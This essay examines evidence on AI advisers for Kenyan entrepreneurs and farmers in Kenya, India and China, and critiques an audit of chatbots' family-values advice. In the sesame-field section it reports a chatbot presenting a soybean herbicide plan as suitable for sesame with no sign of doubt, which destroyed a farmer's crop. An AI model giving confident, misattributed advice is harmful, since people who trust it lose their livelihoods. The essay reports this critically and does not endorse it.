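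The mentor ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and answered questions over WhatsApp. Its system prompt instructed it to advise Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, avoid costly or high-tech ideas, and learn about the business before offering three to five practical strategies. Owners could type a number to hear more about any strategy. Otis and colleagues (2024) explain that GPT-4 might otherwise have advised someone who needed capital to look for venture investors. The prompt steered it towards suggesting family, friends or a *chama*, an informal savings group. The team therefore corrected one likely mismatch before the trial began. The team also warned owners that the advice could be wrong, encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow, and showed them how to describe their situation in detail.

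The other owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers expected these to have almost no effect. Mehmood (2024), for example, had found that business training by text message had no lasting benefit for small entrepreneurs in Kenya. Because of the guides, both groups had received some help and so had a similar reason to give the researchers flattering answers. Only one owner in the trial later mentioned the guides.

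In each survey, owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month. The researchers combined the four figures into an index and capped extreme values. They surveyed everyone four more times in the two months or so after the mentor became available, and 97 per cent of owners completed all four.

### An average that hid losses

After the trial began, monthly profit averaged Ksh 25,987 among owners with the mentor and Ksh 25,699 among those with the guides. Looking only at these averages, an evaluator would have concluded that the mentor was harmless and probably useless.

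However, before collecting any results, the researchers had registered a plan to compare owners who started above the median of the index with those who started below it. The table gives effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely earnings vary between owners. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the mentor made no difference. The researchers adjusted it because they ran several tests.

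| Owners | Effect in the 2024 version (95% confidence interval) | Effect in the published version | Adjusted p-value, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | No clear effect | 0.32 |
| Lower-earning half | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 |
| Higher-earning half | 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | Over 15% better | 0.09 |
| Difference between the halves | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48) | Over 0.20 | 0.02 |

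The halves are almost the same size, so a loss of 0.09 and a gain of 0.19 average out to 0.05. The loss is better established than the gain, and the published article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that higher earners "may have benefited". The overall average is also uncertain, and its interval includes a benefit about as large as that of ordinary business training.

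The loss is relative to similar owners who had the guides. Average monthly profit in the guide group rose by 28 per cent during the study, so many lower earners with the mentor may have earned more than before, but less than they would have without it.

Whether such a result counts as a success depends on the objective. Suppose a kiosk that earns Ksh 10,000 a month loses 10 per cent and a shop that earns Ksh 40,000 gains 15 per cent. Their combined income rises by Ksh 5,000 a month, so a ministry that wants to raise total income would count the result as a success. A charity that wants to reduce poverty would count it as a failure, because the poorer owner lost income.

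### What the messages revealed

The researchers had planned to use survey questions about management, use of time, technology and other topics to explain any effect. The answers showed no consistent pattern, so the researchers examined the 4,810 messages that owners sent to the mentor.

Otis and colleagues' first explanation was that lower earners asked about harder problems. In February 2024, they scored each question by whether its wording was closer to that of a business in serious trouble or one with few difficulties. A question from a shoe seller facing bankruptcy scored high, and one from a food seller with Ksh 20,000 to spend on expansion scored low. Lower earners' questions scored somewhat higher, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.10).

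Later versions of the paper drop this explanation. Lower earners sent slightly more messages than higher earners, on much the same topics, and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues also trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the owner was in the lower-earning or higher-earning half. It was right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing the larger group.

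The two halves differed more in the changes they made to their businesses, which owners described in the later surveys. Among lower earners, about 53 per cent of those with the mentor mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41 per cent of those with the guides. Higher earners with the mentor showed no such increase. They were more likely to mention the AI, and they used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which Otis and colleagues take as a sign of more specific changes. One owner began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts.

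The researchers conclude that lower earners picked generic suggestions that did not suit their businesses. But 55 per cent of higher earners with the guides also mentioned discounts or advertising, so these are unlikely to be bad for business in general. With the mentor, lower earners became about as likely to mention them as successful owners already were. The measure is also crude, because it searches for word fragments such as "offer" and "reduc" and would count an owner who mentioned reducing the shop's debts.

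### The assumption behind a list of suggestions

A discount can help one business and ruin another. Let m be the share of the price that a trader keeps after paying for the goods, and d the discount as a share of the price. To earn as much as before, the trader needs extra sales of:

required increase in sales = d / (m − d)

To make up for a 10 per cent discount, a trader who keeps half of the price after paying for the goods needs to sell 25 per cent more, while one who keeps a fifth needs to sell twice as much as before. "Offer a discount" is therefore good advice only for someone with a wide enough margin or customers who respond strongly to price, and the advice rarely includes either condition.

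The mentor's format made this kind of gap likely. It offered several strategies at once and left the owner to decide which one suited the business. The unstated assumption was that the owner could judge this and could afford to try the idea.

Two conversations in the paper's appendix illustrate the difference this can make. A milk seller from the lower-earning half had lost customers after passing on a supplier's price increase. The mentor suggested loyalty points and bulk discounts, among other things, and later recommended selling other dairy products. The seller could not find a reliable supplier, customers did not like the new products, and yoghurt failed. The mentor's next ideas included cheese, ice cream and training workshops. It had warned that dairy products need proper storage, but it never asked whether the seller had a refrigerator or any money to invest.

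The owner of a fast-food stall beside a minibus station, from the higher-earning half, objected to the suggestions instead. The owner said that unusual dishes would cost more to make, that customers did not have much money, and that sponsoring community events would take capital. Given these details, which its first answer lacked, the mentor then proposed cheap local ingredients, smaller portions and paper loyalty cards. In both conversations the mentor opened with a list of suggestions, despite its instruction to learn about the business first.

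These are only two owners, and the researchers chose them as examples. The evidence that money mattered is also weaker than the evidence that judgement did. Many of the mentor's suggestions cost money to carry out, and a failed experiment takes a larger share of a small income, but the researchers did not test whether lack of cash caused the losses.

### Other explanations

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole split. The researchers planned the comparison in advance, and the difference remained statistically significant after they adjusted for multiple tests. They also planned to compare men with women and frequent ChatGPT users with others, but neither comparison showed a clear difference. However, the estimated gap shrank from 0.27 standard deviations in 2024 to just over 0.20 in the published article. The results were also weaker on another planned version of the index, which comes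 closer to comparing percentage changes. Otis and colleagues argue that reports of zero income distort that version.

It is harder to rule out that the two halves needed different advice. Owners with different problems can ask similar questions. "How can I get more customers?" could come from the owner of a busy shop or a failing one, and the mentor knew only what owners typed. Two owners with equally good judgement could also follow the same suggestion and get different results because one had a better location or more stock, much as the same fertiliser was profitable on some Kenyan farms and not on others. The researchers divided owners by earnings, which reflect these advantages as well as skill.

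The messages also don't show whether an owner chose a bad idea or carried out a good one badly. An owner who wrote "advertising" may have paid for the wrong advertisement or stopped too soon. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether better choices would have prevented the losses. They could have tested this by giving some lower earners an expert's pick from the mentor's list and giving others money to try their own pick.

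The judgement explanation fits the results better than the others the researchers examined, but they arrived at it after seeing the data and abandoning an earlier one. The trial gives much stronger evidence that the mentor's effect was uneven than of why it was uneven.

### Has the pattern recurred?

A current model might ask better questions than GPT-4 did before giving advice, but the mentor's design may matter as much as the model. In *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, Klinger (2024), who works on a similar tool, compares the Kenyan mentor to a brainstorming engine and reports that Otis had "quite different" results from a forthcoming trial of another design. David Holtz, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School that there is "some evidence" that adding human coaches helps. Neither Klinger nor Holtz gives figures.

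Newer trials of AI advice could show whether the uneven effect recurs, but the ones closest to the Kenyan design are still running. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial with 332 owners in Kampala that is due to end in December 2027. It will measure sales and profits, but it has about half as many owners as the Kenyan trial and may be too small to detect a split of the same size. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) covers a trial in Tanzania that runs until the end of 2026. A third trial, *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025), will test a short course on using AI. In a completed trial with 515 start-ups, founders who saw examples of how others used AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest, according to gentic.news. That figure is also an average, and the founders received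 lessons in using AI, not business advice.

Research outside small business suggests when to expect AI to help some users and hurt others. *Verified, not generated* (2026) compares earlier experiments and finds that AI tended to help weaker users most when it supplied expertise they lacked or did a task it could do reliably. It tended to widen gaps or do harm when users had to decide for themselves what to accept. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) found a similar split in a randomised experiment in which people studied a technical subject. Those less skilled with AI gained little from it or did worse, and giving participants concept maps to structure their work narrowed the differences. But inexperience is not always a handicap. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a study by Cao and Bhatia in which AI most encouraged people without management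 experience to start a business, although starting a business does not mean it will be profitable.

In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the Kenyan team recommends asking users about their circumstances at the start, warning them about tactics that reduce profit margins, and referring high-stakes decisions to a person. The trial did not test any of these safeguards. The team also urges organisations to check results separately for different groups of users.

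That check needs a comparison group. Educate!, an organisation that runs business bootcamps for young people, reports that the incomes of participants who received coaching and support on its AI platform were 62 per cent higher after the bootcamp than before. Some of that rise might have happened anyway. In the Kenyan trial, profits rose by 28 per cent among owners who received only a set of guides that almost nobody used.

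## AI farm advisers in Kenya and India

The business mentor in the Kenyan trial based its answers only on GPT-4's training and what the owner typed. Newer AI advisers for farmers also look up manuals, weather forecasts and soil maps, and many take spoken questions in local languages. Farmers like them, and agronomists rate their answers well. Nobody yet knows whether they raise yields or incomes, because the trials that could show this are still running.

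Five of these advisers come from the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), a project in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI*, describe it as a two-year, $4 million investment by the Gates Foundation, aimed at farmers with little schooling or experience of digital tools. One of the five is Farmer.Chat, developed by the non-profit Digital Green. Farmer.Chat had over a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil by February 2026, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026).

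### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) follows one question through an AI advisory service. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, whose rains are late, phones the service and asks in Swahili when to plant. A speech recognition program transcribes her words, and a translation program puts them into English, the language of most good farming manuals. Another program identifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, and requests a forecast. A large language model then receives the question and the forecast, finds the relevant planting calendars in a collection of documents, and writes an answer. The system translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud five to eight seconds after she asked.

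The document collection gives developers some control over the advice. Most of the AIEP teams used between a few dozen and just over 100 sources. Many were manuals from government agencies, Kenya's national research institute KALRO, or CGIAR, an international network of research centres. For Kenyan dairy farmers, Farmer.Chat's collection included training manuals, a table of banned products and posters on cattle housing (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024, *Farmer.Chat*). New users choose a type of farming and a crop before asking their question.

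Each stage can introduce an assumption that the farmer never hears. The first is that the system has interpreted the question correctly. One of the AIEP systems turned the Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" into "mosquitoes" in English, and translation programs sometimes translate one spelling of the word for unmilled rice as "money". A farmer would probably notice an answer about mosquitoes, but might not notice an answer about the wrong crop disease. The problem is worse in smaller languages. Digital Green and its partners recorded 275 hours of Gikuyu speech from more than 500 Kenyan farmers and built the best speech recogniser then available for the language. English translations of its transcripts were still poor, partly because Gikuyu has no standard spelling.

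The next assumption is that the manuals describe the farmer's kind of farm. Collis and colleagues found that some of the available material left out important crops or lacked practical advice for the region. Even a Kenyan bean calendar has to be based on a particular variety, because a slow-growing bean needs a longer rainy season than a fast-growing one. The farmer in Embu did not say which seed she had, how much land she farmed, or whether she planned to eat or sell the beans.

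Advice to buy fertiliser may also fail to account for its cost or the crop's selling price, because the AIEP teams added market prices to answers only where they could get them. An agronomist in the field could ask about prices. Among other improvements, Collis and colleagues hope language models will be able to ask farmers for missing information, which suggests that the systems built between 2023 and 2025 often answered without it.

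### What satisfied users can tell us

The survey firm 60 Decibels interviewed more than 800 farmers about the AIEP systems. Its main measure was the net promoter score, which comes from asking people how likely they are to recommend a service, on a scale from 0 to 10:

net promoter score = % answering 9 or 10 − % answering 6 or less

The AIEP systems had an average score of 60, compared with typical scores of 26 for digital farm services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. But half of the farmers who had not applied the advice said they lacked money or could not get the inputs. Three in ten of those interviewed had a university or other higher qualification, so the survey probably understates how often poorer farmers face these obstacles.

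A second survey, 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), looked more closely at what farmers did. Interviewers phoned 450 randomly chosen users in Kenya, reminded them of questions they had recently asked the app, and asked what they had done as a result. The interviewers had not seen the app's answers, so they could not prompt farmers to repeat them. The firm then compared each farmer's account with the app's answer.

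Two-thirds of the farmers had acted on an answer, 49 per cent had done something that matched it at least partly, and about a quarter had followed it fully. These figures are more informative than the 70 per cent who said they had used the advice in the past month. But the actions are still self-reported, and a match does not show that the advice was good. In one case, the app recommended raising black soldier flies and the farmer bought pesticides instead. As with Watson's agreement rates, a mismatch could mean that either the app or the farmer was wrong.

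Satisfaction was even higher than in the first survey, with a net promoter score of 63, and 78 per cent of farmers said the app had given them a "much better" season. The survey had no comparison group, so good rains or high prices could account for some of that. Farmers can tell straight away whether an answer is quick, clear and polite, but may need a whole season to find out whether it was right, and may never learn what a different answer would have earned them. Kenyan farmers also approved of the advice under Training and Visit, though most did not apply it.

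### Testing answers against expert-checked facts

Digital Green has also built a system whose accuracy it can test. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, started from questions farmers had asked Farmer.Chat. Four agricultural experts, most of them based in Bihar, corrected draft answers and added local details such as approved pesticides and planting dates. Software then split 11,966 approved answers into about 110,000 "golden facts", each containing one instruction, such as to apply 60 kilograms of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice.

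The team trained GPT-4o Mini, a small and cheap language model, to produce these facts when it saw a question. A second model turns them into a friendly reply with safety warnings. Two of the main tests were:

recall = golden facts that the answer includes / all golden facts for the question

precision = statements in the answer that match a golden fact / all statements in the answer

Training raised recall from 26.2 to 50.3 per cent. The average approved answer contains about nine facts, of which the model included roughly two before training and between four and five afterwards. Precision fell from 64.3 to 53.3 per cent. Singh and colleagues accept this drop because they consider a missing safety precaution more dangerous than a slightly imprecise recommendation. Precision counts only the statements that match a golden fact, and the others may still be true.

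A separate test looked for answers that contradicted the experts. On 200 questions about pesticides, the full system contradicted them 1.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.2 per cent for untrained models. That difference is only a few contradictions, too few to establish that the full system is safer. Agronomists who compared answers without knowing their source preferred the trained model's in 203 of 308 cases.

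These tests measure how close an answer comes to what the experts would tell a typical farmer in Bihar. The team also checks whether answers are specific, looking for a named crop, a place, a time, a quantity, a comparison or condition, a reason and a clear action, but not a price. Their example of specific advice is "apply 120 kg of Urea per hectare at 21 and 45 days after transplanting". This passes because it gives a quantity and a time, but it could also be a blanket recommendation for every rice field in the state.

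Tailored advice could even lower the score. Suppose a farmer can afford only half as much urea, and the chatbot explains how best to use 60 kilograms. The rules for detecting contradictions treat amounts that do not overlap as a serious conflict, so the answer could count as an error. In Busia, the same rule would have penalised an adviser who recommended the profitable half-teaspoon of fertiliser instead of the official teaspoon. Another part of the score measures whether farmers can easily apply the advice, but the scoring model has no information about a farmer's budget unless the question mentions it.

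The experts allowed for some differences in what farmers want by keeping both an organic and a chemical method where both were reasonable. They agreed on doses over 90 per cent of the time and less often on choices like this one. The high agreement on doses is reassuring if the experts judged them independently, but they may have learned the same official figures.

AIEP's own test had a similar problem. Agronomists in Kenya and India prepared 114 questions with model answers, and rated several language models highly on them, with no significant differences between the models. But the agronomists struggled to write demanding questions with a single right answer, because the answer usually depended on what the plot had grown before, how much fertiliser it had already received, and what the farmer could buy. The models seemed to know enough about farming in general, but the test could not show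 how well they would do with a particular farm.

Accuracy scores also do not measure how easy the service is to use. IFPRI's *Beyond the model* gives the example of an app that hides its language settings, so a farmer may give up before reaching an answer in a language they understand.

### A correct diagnosis and an unaffordable spray

*An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a Kenyan maize grower who asks an AI app for help in Kikuyu and photographs the damaged leaves. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys crops across Africa, and recommends a chemical spray, but the farmer can't afford it. The example shows how an answer can pass a test of accuracy and still be of little use.

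"Can't afford it" could mean two different things. The spray may be worth buying, but the farmer does not have the cash. Or it may cost more than the maize it saves. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Maize sells for Ksh 3,000 a sack, and the farmer can choose between the spray and a cheaper method that kills fewer caterpillars:

| | Spray, costing Ksh 4,000 | Cheaper method, costing Ksh 500 |
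|---|---|---|
| Heavy infestation | Saves 3 sacks, a gain of Ksh 5,000 | Saves 1 sack, a gain of Ksh 2,500 |
| Light infestation | Saves 1 sack, a loss of Ksh 1,000 | Saves a third of a sack, a gain of Ksh 500 |

If the infestation is heavy, a farmer with enough cash should spray, while one who has only Ksh 1,000 should use the cheaper method. If the app mentions only the spray, the poorer farmer may do nothing and miss out on Ksh 2,500. A loan could fix this problem, since the farmer can't afford the recommended treatment. If the infestation is light, spraying loses money for any farmer, including one who borrows to pay for it.

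The app can identify a pest from a photograph of one leaf, but the photograph doesn't show how much of the field the pest has reached. To choose between the four cells of the table, the app would have to ask how extensive the damage is and how much the farmer can spend. A test that checks only whether the app names the right pest and an approved chemical would give it full marks in all four cells.

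CGIAR researchers tested ChatGPT on weed control for cassava in Nigeria. Koo reports in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* that the answers were "not technically inaccurate", but some were too general and others recommended materials that farmers might not be able to afford. That was an early test of a general chatbot, and current models may do better, especially if the farmer mentions a budget.

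It is hard to say how common the problem is. Among the 137 Farmer.Chat users in Kenya who had not applied any advice in the past month, 19 per cent gave lack of money as a reason and 7 per cent said the materials were unavailable. Most said they planned to apply the advice later. These figures are much lower than those in the AIEP survey, but half the Farmer.Chat users had been to a university or polytechnic, and some of those who planned to act later may have been waiting until they had the money.

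### The sesame field in Chuzhou

The second example is a real case. In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu in Chuzhou, in the Chinese province of Anhui, asked an AI app how to control weeds and insects in his sesame. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese news report based partly on the conversation. The app gave him a complete plan for spraying the crop by drone with two herbicides, haloxyfop and fomesafen, and two insecticides. He followed it, and by the next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds. He lost about 25 acres, worth roughly 150,000 yuan according to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*.

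Local pesticide dealers said fomesafen is meant to kill broadleaf weeds in soybean fields and must not be sprayed on sesame. Agricultural technicians added that farmers can use it with some other crops, but only by aiming it at the weeds, because spraying a whole field would kill the crop. Sesame is itself a broadleaf plant (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*).

This was an error rather than a mismatch, because the plan was bad advice even for its intended use, spraying sesame from a drone. The app had information about the crop and the method, and the plan was meant to do what Wu wanted, which was to kill the weeds and keep the sesame. More money, different soil or a different region would not have saved his crop. According to the technicians, any sesame grower who followed the plan would have had the same result.

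The app falsely presented the plan as one for sesame, although the advice may have begun as a mismatch. The app's customer service said that it has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the web. It may have taken the recommendation from a page about soybeans, where the advice would have been right, but the company had not identified the source when the report appeared. The case would be closer to a mismatch if Wu had asked only about "my field" and the app had assumed soybeans without saying so.

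The app may have had no good herbicide to recommend. 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024), in *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, surveyed China's main sesame-growing areas and found that broadleaf weeds were hard to control and that farmers had far too few suitable herbicides. The app gave Wu a full plan with no sign of doubt, whereas a human adviser might have told him to weed some other way.

Wu had been sceptical of the app when he started using it about a year earlier. After months of useful answers about fertiliser and pesticides, he came to follow its advice completely. If someone had surveyed him in June, he would probably have rated it highly. He had never noticed the small-print warning at the top of the conversation that AI answers may be wrong. He said a reminder in the plan itself would have stopped him.

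The two examples call for different safeguards. Checking answers against expert facts could have caught the herbicide, if the experts had covered sesame, but the armyworm spray would have passed. Asking about the farmer's budget would have helped only with the spray. Wu used Doubao, a general chatbot, according to 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), which also notes that Anhui runs a free telephone line staffed by agricultural experts. Some Farmer.Chat users already get a second opinion. One Kenyan farmer told 60 Decibels that he confirms recommendations with a farm supply shop. A shopkeeper might well have recognised a soybean herbicide, although shops also profit from what they recommend.

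### Trials of practice, yield and income

Some of the large gains reported for these advisers do not come from trials. Virtual Agronomist, a WhatsApp adviser, had 87,000 users by February 2025, and Collis and colleagues cite a report that users' yields were 1.4 to 1.9 times those of non-users. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* mentions profit gains of "up to 4.7 times". Farmers who sign up may already have had better land or more money than those who do not, and "up to" describes only the best case.

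The closest completed trial tested a digital advisory service for rice farmers in eastern India, though its evaluators do not describe the service as an AI chatbot. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025) covers 13,675 farmers, some of whom were randomly chosen to get access first. The service improved farmers' knowledge and practices, raised yields modestly and made crop loss much less likely. The benefits were concentrated in areas hit by certain kinds of weather, so advice that arrives in time for a flood or a dry spell may help farmers more than better routine advice.

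Two randomised trials are now testing Farmer.Chat. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. A quarter of the villages get the app, a quarter get videos meant to raise farmers' ambitions, a quarter get both, and the rest get neither. The main outcomes are farmers' use of advice, their knowledge and practices, and their ability to make decisions. Production, income and food security are secondary. The trial ends in March 2027. The second trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 villages, runs until the end of 2027, and includes productivity among its main outcomes.

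The choice of outcomes matters because a farmer can adopt every recommended practice and still lose money, as the maize package showed. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* may be the most useful trial in this respect. It measures fertiliser spending and gross margin (sales minus the cost of inputs) among farmers in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria. The trial can show whether explaining the risks changes what farmers invest and earn, as it seemed to in the earlier Nigerian trial of fertiliser advice. It cannot show whether having an AI adviser is better than having none, because all of the farmers can use one.

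J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot in Kenya that addresses the armyworm problem more directly, with a system that combines AI advice and help coordinating farm services. The pilot compares this system with business as usual until January 2027. A full trial will then add a group that gets only the advice. If farmers who get both do much better than those who get only advice, lack of information was not the main obstacle.

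### What conversation changes

Pethe recalls *Krishi Darshan*, a weekly programme on Indian television that gave the same farming advice to millions of viewers. Extension officers could give better advice, but there are too few of them. Estimates for Kenya range from one officer per 1,000 farmers to one per 5,000. Farmers can ask a chatbot a question when a pest appears, without waiting for a scheduled visit or relying on a contact farmer to pass on the message.

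It also lets the farmer reply, which a radio programme or leaflet does not. A farmer who is told to use a spray that costs too much can say so and ask for something cheaper, much as the owner of the fast-food stall did with the business mentor. But the farmer has to know that the objection is relevant, and a farmer who trusts the adviser may assume that the first answer is the only one.

Farmers' questions also give developers information that Training and Visit rarely passed back to researchers. Digital Green has used more than 2.2 million of them to prepare its test questions. For the fact-based system, its staff grouped similar questions and prioritised the 20 per cent of question types that account for 70 per cent of all questions. This is a sensible use of four experts' time, but it means that answers about unusual crops and circumstances are checked least. The questions also don't show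 what happened to the crop after farmers followed the advice. Farmer.Chat asks users to rate its answers, but they can do so long before the harvest.

Chatbots can repeat the faults in the documents they draw on, even when they answer a farmer's own questions. Koo writes that most extension services provide standard packages of advice for each crop and zone, and these services wrote many of the manuals that the chatbots use. If a manual recommends one dose of fertiliser for a whole district, the chatbot can explain that dose in Swahili, answer questions about it and adjust the planting date to the forecast, but the dose may still be wrong for the farm. The farmer may also trust the advice more than a leaflet because it came as a reply to a personal question.

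*Agri-SAGE* (2026) is a research system for maize growers in the Indian state of Karnataka. The state's official package has fixed sowing dates and a fixed fertiliser schedule. The researchers used a computer model of crop growth to simulate the package's yields over ten years of weather, then gave those yields to a language model as the target to beat. Unlike the package, the system can change the dates and doses to suit the weather. But it keeps the package's objective, judging a plan by the size of the harvest rather than by what the farmer earns from it.

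A better document would state the cost of the dose and, like the more successful advice in the earlier Nigerian trial, the return at different crop prices. A chatbot could give the same information and ask which price the farmer expects.

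## Chatbots' advice on marriage, family and work

Personal advice is harder to judge than farming advice because people often disagree about what it should achieve. A farmer who asks an AI adviser about armyworm wants to save the crop. But if a husband expects his wife to leave her job after the wedding, she has to weigh her own plans against peace with two families. People in different countries, or in the same family, would weigh these differently.

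In April 2026 an independent researcher published an audit of how chatbots handle conflicts between individuals and their family or community. It concluded that three leading models favour the individual more than local people do in nine of ten countries. But the audit compared the advice with the wrong survey questions, so its figures for the gap between the advice and local values are unusable. Its evidence that advice changes with the user's country is better.

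### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) presents ten dilemmas that all end with "What should I do?" In one, a student is failing a degree that their parents chose and borrowed money for. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Others involve an arranged marriage, a doctor who dismisses a patient's doubts, and a relative who is harming people outside the family.

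Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, each answered every dilemma. Each dilemma had three versions for each of nine countries: one in the local language, one in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. The American version was in English and named no country. The models gave 840 answers in total.

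Two other language models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and compared them with national results from the World Values Survey (2023), which interviews people in dozens of countries about their beliefs:

gap = score of the answer − survey value for the user's country

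The average gap was +0.76, which Jeripity Venkata interprets as a consistent push towards Western individualism. The table gives the results by country, calculated from the audit's figures.

| Country | Average score of answers | Average survey value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.9 |
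| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.4 |

Russia, China and Brazil have larger gaps than India, although Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps. The answers to Indian users were almost exactly balanced, at 3.04.

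### The wrong survey questions

The survey values come from five questions, each of which is supposed to measure attitudes to a particular topic. The survey's codebook shows that four of the five are about something else:

| Question | Topic according to the audit | What the survey asks about | Dilemmas it was used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
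| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Keeping a career after marriage |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women | Moving abroad, reporting a relative |
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in life | Seeing a therapist, missing a religious event |

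Only Q6 has the right label, so the comparison is wrong for eight of the ten dilemmas. On the dilemma of the student who hates the degree, China gets the most collectivist value possible, 1.00, because Chinese people reported so much confidence in their government. Mexico gets the most individualist value, 5.00, because Mexicans reported so little. India's 1.00 on women's careers after marriage comes from Indians' confidence in universities.

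The survey has questions that would have fitted better. They cover whether divorce is justifiable (Q185), whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent (Q38), whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce (Q33), and whether obedience is an important quality in a child (Q17).

Jeripity Venkata checked the choice of topics by asking GPT-4o to match each dilemma to one of the five, and it agreed on seven out of ten. But matching a dilemma about an arranged marriage to attitudes to divorce does not test whether Q45 measures those attitudes.

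### Values that the formula cannot produce

The audit's survey values have a second problem. Jeripity Venkata describes converting each national average to a scale from 1 to 5 like this:

value = 1 + 4 × (national average − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

A country can score exactly 5.00 only if every respondent gives the highest possible answer, and exactly 1.00 only if every respondent gives the lowest. The audit has seven such scores and explains them as national averages at the floor or ceiling of the scale. The World Values Survey's results for Japan rule this out. When asked about greater respect for authority, 1,091 people called it a bad thing, 226 did not mind and 25 called it a good thing. The formula turns those answers into 4.59, but the audit has 5.00.

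Other values are also wrong. The middle column below shows the formula's results for the survey's published answers. Weighting the answers to match the population could change these results slightly, but could not produce a 5.00.

| Question and country | Value from the formula | Value in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Q45, Japan | 4.59 | 5.00 |
| Q31, Germany | 4.16 | 5.00 |
| Q31, United States | 3.99 | 4.65 |
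| Q31, China | 3.24 | 3.08 |
| Q71, United States | 3.56 | 4.10 |
| Q75, China | 2.07 | 1.59 |

In the World Values Survey's data for Q31, Germans disagreed most that men make better business executives, Americans slightly less and Chinese respondents less still. The audit's three values keep those differences in proportion but make them about twice as large. This would happen if the calculation had set the lowest and highest countries in some group to 1 and 5, instead of the lowest and highest possible answers. The audit is unlikely to have used the right questions and merely misprinted their numbers, because its "obedience" values closely track the answers about business executives.

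The gap between the advice scores and the survey averages would not be meaningful even with the right questions and the right formula, because the two 1-to-5 scales measure different things. The scoring models give a 3 to balanced advice, whereas a 3 on the survey scale means only that the average answer fell halfway between the extremes.

### Japan's apparent reversal

Japan was the only country where the advice seemed more collectivist than local values. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan in the models' training data. The mislabelled Q45, which gave Japan a 5.00 on both marriage dilemmas, would explain only a small part of the gap. Correcting that value to 4.59 would reduce the gap from −0.43 to about −0.35, and without the marriage and women's career dilemmas the gap was slightly larger, at −0.48.

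The reversal comes from the survey values as a whole. Answers for Japan averaged 3.68, close to the scores for China and Mexico and only 0.23 below Nigeria's. But Japan's average survey value was twice Nigeria's, partly because Japan's value for religion was also 5.00. The models may well have learned stereotypes about Japan, but this result is not evidence of them.

### What may survive

Without a usable comparison with local values, the average gap, the ranking of countries and the Japanese reversal are all unsupported. So is the finding that the bias is strongest on women's careers and arranged marriage, because each topic's gap depends on the survey value for that topic.

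The scores may still be informative. They averaged about 3.8, on the individualist side of balanced. Gemini's answers scored over 0.4 lower than those of the other two models, and the faulty comparison cannot explain that difference because all three were compared with the same survey values. DeepSeek-V3 also rated support for personal autonomy at about 4.6 out of 5. But the two scoring models agreed only moderately (correlation 0.58), and no human checked their scores.

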